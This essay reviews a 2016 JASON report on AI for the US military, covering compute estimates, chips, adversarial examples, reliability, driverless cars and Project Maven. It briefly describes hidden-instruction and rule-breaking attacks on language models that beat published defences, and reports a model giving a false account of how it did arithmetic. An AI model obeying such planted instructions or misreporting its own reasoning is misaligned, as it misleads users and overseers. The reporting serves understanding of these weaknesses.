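- capturing experts' judgment, except to label data;
- physical and deterministic modelling, such as computer vision based on physics;
- direct computation on complex symbols, such as attempts to build thinking machines out of programs that solve logic puzzles;
- rule-based systems designed never to make an error;
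- systems that imitate biological minds.

It admitted that "a lively argument could be had" over any of these, and that neural networks had once been a backwater themselves.

Computer-checked proofs are the best test of the list. A proof checker such as Lean works directly on symbols and rejects any step that breaks its rules, so it resembles two of the five fields. People once had to write such proofs by hand, which was slow. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years to write one for the odd order theorem, a result in algebra, and finished in 2012. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with reinforcement learning, wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard. In 2026 Anthropic's models also wrote their proof of the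 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean.

JASON has two defences. The first is a footnote exempting the use of logic solvers to verify software and hardware, which JASON called "a lively and important sub-field". The exemption does not cover mathematics, but the methods are closely related. The better defence is that the big change came in the neural networks that write the proofs, rather than in the proof checkers.

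The list is partly right. Hand-written expert systems and imitations of biological minds have remained marginal, and engineers now often use physical models to train networks in simulation. But JASON mistakenly judged each field alone. It had just argued that neural networks benefit from being combined with other methods. By the same reasoning, a neglected method might become far more useful once a network could operate it.

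### How much computing a network needs

JASON estimated how much computation training takes by multiplying three numbers. A training set had a million to 100 million examples, the program went through them about 1,000 times, and each example took 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The product is 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. Elsewhere in the report JASON put the number of passes at a few dozen, which would lower this estimate by more than a factor of ten.

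JASON also wrote that engineers sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. At 10¹³ operations a second each, 16 chips running for 14 days could do:

16 × 10¹³ × 14 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ operations

Real training is slower, since a GPU reached only about 40% of its peak efficiency on the network JASON used as a test.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 2.5 million times the two-week figure, and JASON's 16 chips would have needed about 100,000 years to do it. Epoch AI's estimates are rough, but it expects even those it labels "speculative" to be within a factor of 30, and an error that large would still leave Grok 4's run more than 80,000 times the two-week figure. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, may have used more. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, repeats *New York Times* figures of nearly 10²⁷ operations for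 GPT-6 Astra and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1.

The GPT-1 figure is about a tenth of the computation 16 chips could do in two weeks in 2016. The machines JASON described could therefore easily have trained the first model in the series that led to ChatGPT, but researchers in 2016 lacked a good way to use them.

JASON's estimate was right about ordinary practice, but exceptional models soon exceeded it. Epoch AI found that two versions of AlphaGo published in 2017 each took more than 10²³ operations to train, over ten times as many as any earlier model. Language models reached that level two years later.

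JASON reasoned that doubling both the network and its training data would quadruple the training time, so hardware would have to become four times faster to keep training within two weeks. Companies instead bought more chips and let training run for longer than two weeks. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the use of more chips has probably been the biggest source of growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, and on past trends the leading runs would last nine months by around 2027. JASON could have considered the use of more chips, because it cited a report from the Chinese company Baidu that training speed kept rising in step with the number of chips, up to 128.

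One trend that JASON noted later reversed. It observed that newer networks in the ImageNet competition were "doing more with fewer parameters", or weights. GoogLeNet had 7 million in 2014, against 140 million for the earlier VGG16. (JASON says VGG won the competition in 2013, but its own footnote dates the VGG paper to 2014.) GPT-3 had 175 billion. More computing still doesn't guarantee a better model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a reply to it, Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations.

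### Chips

For decades, smaller transistors had made each generation of chips much more efficient, but JASON pointed out that this had largely ended. A new generation of manufacturing used to let a chip do 180% more operations for the same energy, and JASON now expected only about 20% more. It thought most future gains would come from better chip designs and better-optimised networks.

This forecast was right. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a roughly thousandfold rise over ten years in the speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run neural networks. Simpler number formats accounted for a factor of 16, instructions that do many calculations at once for 12.5, and skipping zeros for 2. Better manufacturing contributed just 2.5, which is also what JASON's 20% comes to when compounded over the five nominal generations between Nvidia's older and newer chips. Dally's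 decade began before the report, and Nvidia has an interest in praising its own designs, but the three design changes together gave a factor of 400, far more than manufacturing did. JASON had discussed all three changes.

More recent figures support this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. JASON had stressed memory too, since fetching a number from a separate memory chip could take over 100 times as much energy as reading it from the processor's own memory.

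JASON also expected GPUs to close "essentially all" of the gap with special-purpose chips in training neural networks, and much of the gap in running trained ones. In theory, a special-purpose chip in 2016 could do three to six times as many operations as a GPU for the same energy. GPUs caught up in speed, mostly by adding special circuits for neural networks. Nvidia's B200 GPU and Google's Ironwood, a special-purpose chip from 2025, both peak at about 4,500 trillion low-precision operations a second.

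Special-purpose chips were still used for training. Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), announced in 2016, was meant only for running networks, but Google now trains its leading models on TPUs. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of these chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Sales don't measure efficiency, and Google may use TPUs to avoid paying Nvidia's prices. The forecast was partly right, because GPUs closed the gap in speed, but there is too little evidence to show that they also closed it in energy use.

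### Who can do the research

JASON was right that cutting-edge research increasingly needed "large organizations", and the trend went much further than the report suggested. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and companies came to own most of the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. That is about ten times what the Pentagon spent on all its unclassified AI work in fiscal 2020.

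Smaller groups can still do important research if someone else has paid to train the model. Epoch had GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, attack the Firefox browser in a controlled test. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into six versions, for about $1,000 each, by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users.

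## Reliability, driverless vehicles and military use

JASON's main criticism of deep learning was that nobody knew how to engineer it properly. Engineers use "ilities" to mean the qualities a product needs beyond working under favorable conditions, such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. JASON added "attackability", meaning how easily an enemy can make a system fail. It called the neglect of these qualities "a potential roadblock" to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone must be accountable for mistakes.

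JASON judged AI's maturity on a scale from Mary Shaw, a computer scientist who asked in 1990 whether software engineering was really engineering. On her scale, a field begins as a craft, practised by virtuosos and talented amateurs. It becomes commercial when skilled workers make products by following procedures learned through trial and error. It becomes professional engineering once it has a science that lets trained people analyse a design and predict how it will behave. Compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions for a chip, went through all three stages. JASON put AI "somewhere early in the second stage".

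### Why networks may resist engineering

JASON doubted that AI would follow the same path as compilers. The code that trains and runs a network is ordinary software, and engineers can check it in the ordinary way. The weights are harder to deal with, and the argument about them has four steps:

1. Training sets millions or billions of weights, whose values depend on the examples, their order and the training method.
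2. Nobody can tell from the weights exactly how the network reaches its answers.
3. So nobody can know how it will respond to every possible input.
4. So engineers cannot verify it as they verify other software.

The third step does not quite follow from the second. Anyone can find out how a network responds to a picture by running it, without understanding its weights, but there are too many possible pictures to test them all. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are about 10^7,200,000 possible images. Conventional programs also have too many inputs to test one by one, but an engineer can reason about whole classes of inputs from the code. For example, a rule that sounds an alarm below 500 feet covers every altitude. A network's weights contain no such readable rules, so an engineer cannot reason from them in the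 same way.

Verification also needs a specification, and nobody can write down exactly which images show a panda. A network can learn to recognize pandas without such a definition, but engineers then have nothing exact to check it against. JASON did not discuss this problem, which would remain even if engineers could understand the network's weights.

### The panda and the gibbon

JASON illustrated the danger with an experiment by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. Their network looked at a photograph of a panda and gave "panda" a probability of 57.7%. The researchers then used back-propagation in an unusual way. They kept the weights fixed and computed how the error E would change with each number x in the picture. They moved every number slightly in the direction that increased the error:

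x′ = x + 0.007 × sign(∂E/∂x)

The pattern of changes looks like coloured static, and the network classified it as a nematode worm with 8.2% confidence. Adding it to the image at a weight of 0.007 changes each brightness value by about one step on a 256-step scale. People still see the same panda, but the network classified the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Such small changes matter because they all push the same way. Suppose a neuron takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Moving each input by 0.007 in the worst direction changes the neuron's sum by

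150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01 ≈ 10.5

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.03. In the last layer of a network, raising one answer's score by 10.5 multiplies its odds by about 36,000.

JASON concluded that there will "always be pockets which are misclassified". Goodfellow and his colleagues had made the more worrying argument that the errors fill broad regions rather than small pockets. This helps explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another that does the same job, so an enemy may not need a copy of the network it wants to attack.

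Defences have improved since then, but not enough. In adversarial training, engineers alter pictures during training and teach the network to label them correctly. On a standard test with small photographs, the best networks of 2024 still got about a quarter of the altered pictures wrong.

Another defence, randomised smoothing, runs a network on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, it is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any alteration below a certain size. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues could guarantee correct answers on 71% of ImageNet photographs for alterations of size up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The panda's alteration was about 1.5 by that measure. Engineers can now prove that a network's answer will hold for pictures they have never tried, but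 only for pictures very close to one they have. The proof does not cover a tank seen from a new angle or under a camouflage net.

Language models have a similar weakness, which bears out JASON's warning that deep learning is open to attack. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that a model will read, or word a request so that the model breaks its rules. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against such tricks and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never worked.

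### Mistakes without an enemy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Given several tries, each of the five could answer at least one question in every group of variants, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

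Models score somewhat lower on the test than they would on a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But even a small error rate matters a great deal in long jobs. A machine that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

Wording can matter as much as repetition, so a single score can hide both weaknesses and strengths. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded versions of standard questions, including school arithmetic problems. The median model solved 93.8% of the arithmetic problems in their original wording, but it failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved. Of the problems it had originally failed, it solved 64% in at least one other wording.

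Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models scored only 65.6%, even with three tries at each question.

These results also bear on JASON's finding that networks had passed typical human performance on many tasks, including object detection. Its evidence included a fall in error rates from 25% to about 3%, compared with about 5% for people. JASON called the task captioning, but the figures match the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The finding is partly right because networks beat people on that fixed test, but ten years later much stronger models still miss things that people see at a glance.

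### Has AI become an engineering discipline?

JASON wrote that the mass of weights made it "impossible to really understand exactly how the network does what it does". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, has weakened that claim. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach. The researchers could tell from their trace that this explanation was false. But they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts were partial.

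Testing is more useful for now, but it has a statistical limit. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The result holds only if the trials resemble real use, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

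AI has moved well into Shaw's commercial stage. Companies have standard ways to test models before release, monitor them in use and replace them when they fail, and much of this resembles practice for other software. But AI developers cannot yet predict specific failures the way professional engineers can calculate, before a bridge is built, whether it will carry a load. They can predict roughly how much a larger network's average error will fall, but they have to test the network to learn which easy questions it will get wrong. JASON was right that networks were immature in the "ilities", and right to suspect that the cause lay in the networks themselves. Its advice to support a discipline of AI engineering was good, and that discipline is still incomplete.

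### Driverless cars

JASON gave two accounts of driverless cars that are hard to reconcile. It wrote in its summary that they were "now limited less by technology than by policy", but in its chapter on military uses that, after millions of hours on the road, their performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments".

The later chapter was right, not the summary, because companies had permission to run driverless cars in several places well before they had cars that could drive safely. Florida stopped requiring a driver inside an autonomous vehicle in 2016, but driverless taxis did not appear there for years. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a fully driverless service to the public only in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a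 year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and now operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's remote staff still assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times from July to September, or about once every 206 miles.

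JASON had named road construction as a hard case because a car must work out which lane markings are old and misleading. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed freeway work zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It changed the software and returned to freeways in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Six days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Policy does limit the cars here, but only because the technology failed first and the software change did not fix the problem.

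On average, though, the cars seem much safer than people. Waymo says that over more than 270 million miles to June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo has now covered about that distance, but the calculation assumes that the driver stays the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its cars and software make firm conclusions difficult.

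JASON used driverless cars to argue against the Pentagon's belief that machines needed general intelligence to cope with open settings. In 2016 the cars did not work well enough to support that argument. In 2026 they support it fairly well, at least on city streets that Waymo has mapped and with people on call to help.

### Convoys

JASON expected driverless military ground vehicles to need "at least a decade of challenging work". Armies might accept somewhat lower safety standards than the public, but they would want the vehicles to do more. As an easier first step, it imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the others follow, using the driver's plans and the sensors on all the trucks. Even that would raise awkward cases, such as a traffic light changing halfway along the convoy, or the driver taking a wrong turn and needing every truck to reverse.

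The US Army was already trying something similar. Lockheed Martin had demonstrated self-driving convoy kits for it in 2014, and soldiers later tested Leader-Follower, a system in which unmanned cargo trucks trailed one with a driver. The Army did not equip its whole truck fleet with the system. In 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, hired three companies, including Forterra, to try newer software on the same kind of truck. In August 2025 the Army paid Forterra and two other companies $15.5 million to make prototypes of self-driving infantry vehicles.

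JASON's estimate was right. More than eight years after its report, the Army was still buying prototypes. Ukraine's forces keep drivers out of danger in a simpler way, by carrying supplies and collecting the wounded with ground robots that soldiers mostly steer by remote control.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched its best-known AI programme, Project Maven, in April 2017, three months after JASON reported. Drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's software was meant to pick out people, vehicles and buildings. JASON had described a similar use without having seen the Pentagon's own programmes. Engineers once had to build a careful model of every target they wanted software to recognise, but now they could train a learning system on photographs of targets and of other things, and retrain it when new targets appeared.

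Maven's team labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the first version. When the software went into use against Islamic State that December, the landscape differed from the training videos, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals, according to Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project. His team had to refine the software during its first days in the field. JASON had warned that training data might not represent the real world. It had also found that most AI models need "at least periodic retraining", which the Pentagon's purchasing system would have to handle. JASON was right on both points, and right to advise saving and labelling military data.

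Google, an early contractor on Maven, left after thousands of its employees protested, and the software company Palantir became the main supplier. In February 2024 American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Bloomberg reported that month that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

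The corps still found Maven very useful. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it could match the output of the targeting staff of some 2,000 who worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software that is worse than a soldier at recognising a tank can still save work if it searches far more pictures and a soldier checks what it finds. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion.

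JASON was therefore right that assisting people was a key use of AI and would come early. It was less accurate in calling mistakes like the one with the panda "likely intolerable" in military systems. Commanders have tolerated a high error rate because people check the software's output before a weapon is used. This safeguard depends on how careful the checks are, and a staff of 20 doing the work of 2,000 has little time for each target.

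JASON advised the Pentagon to look for uses of AI in embedded devices. The advice was good, though it named no particular use, and Ukraine has since shown the value of such devices in drones. Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target, so some drones carry a chip that recognises the target and steers the last stretch in place of the human operator. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

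### Buying and testing

JASON's broadest forecast was that AI would be "integral to most future DoD systems and platforms". The Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects by April 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to about three million staff. But a count of projects doesn't show how many weapons depend on AI, and for decades the military will still use many ships and aircraft designed without it. The forecast gave no date and remains undecided, though the Pentagon has moved closer to fulfilling it.

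In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. This addresses JASON's concern that purchasing would be too slow for software that changes often, but it makes testing harder. JASON had noted that networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on rare cases, so a new version can fail where the old one passed. Each update needs fresh tests, and JASON wanted those tests to go beyond the written requirements and look for unexpected weaknesses. It did not say how the Pentagon could test models that thoroughly while updating them quickly.

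The Pentagon has been slower to develop the staff and rules for this work. JASON called for a cadre of knowledgeable officials in 2017, but the GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not fully defined who belonged to its AI workforce. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons from 94 staff to 46.
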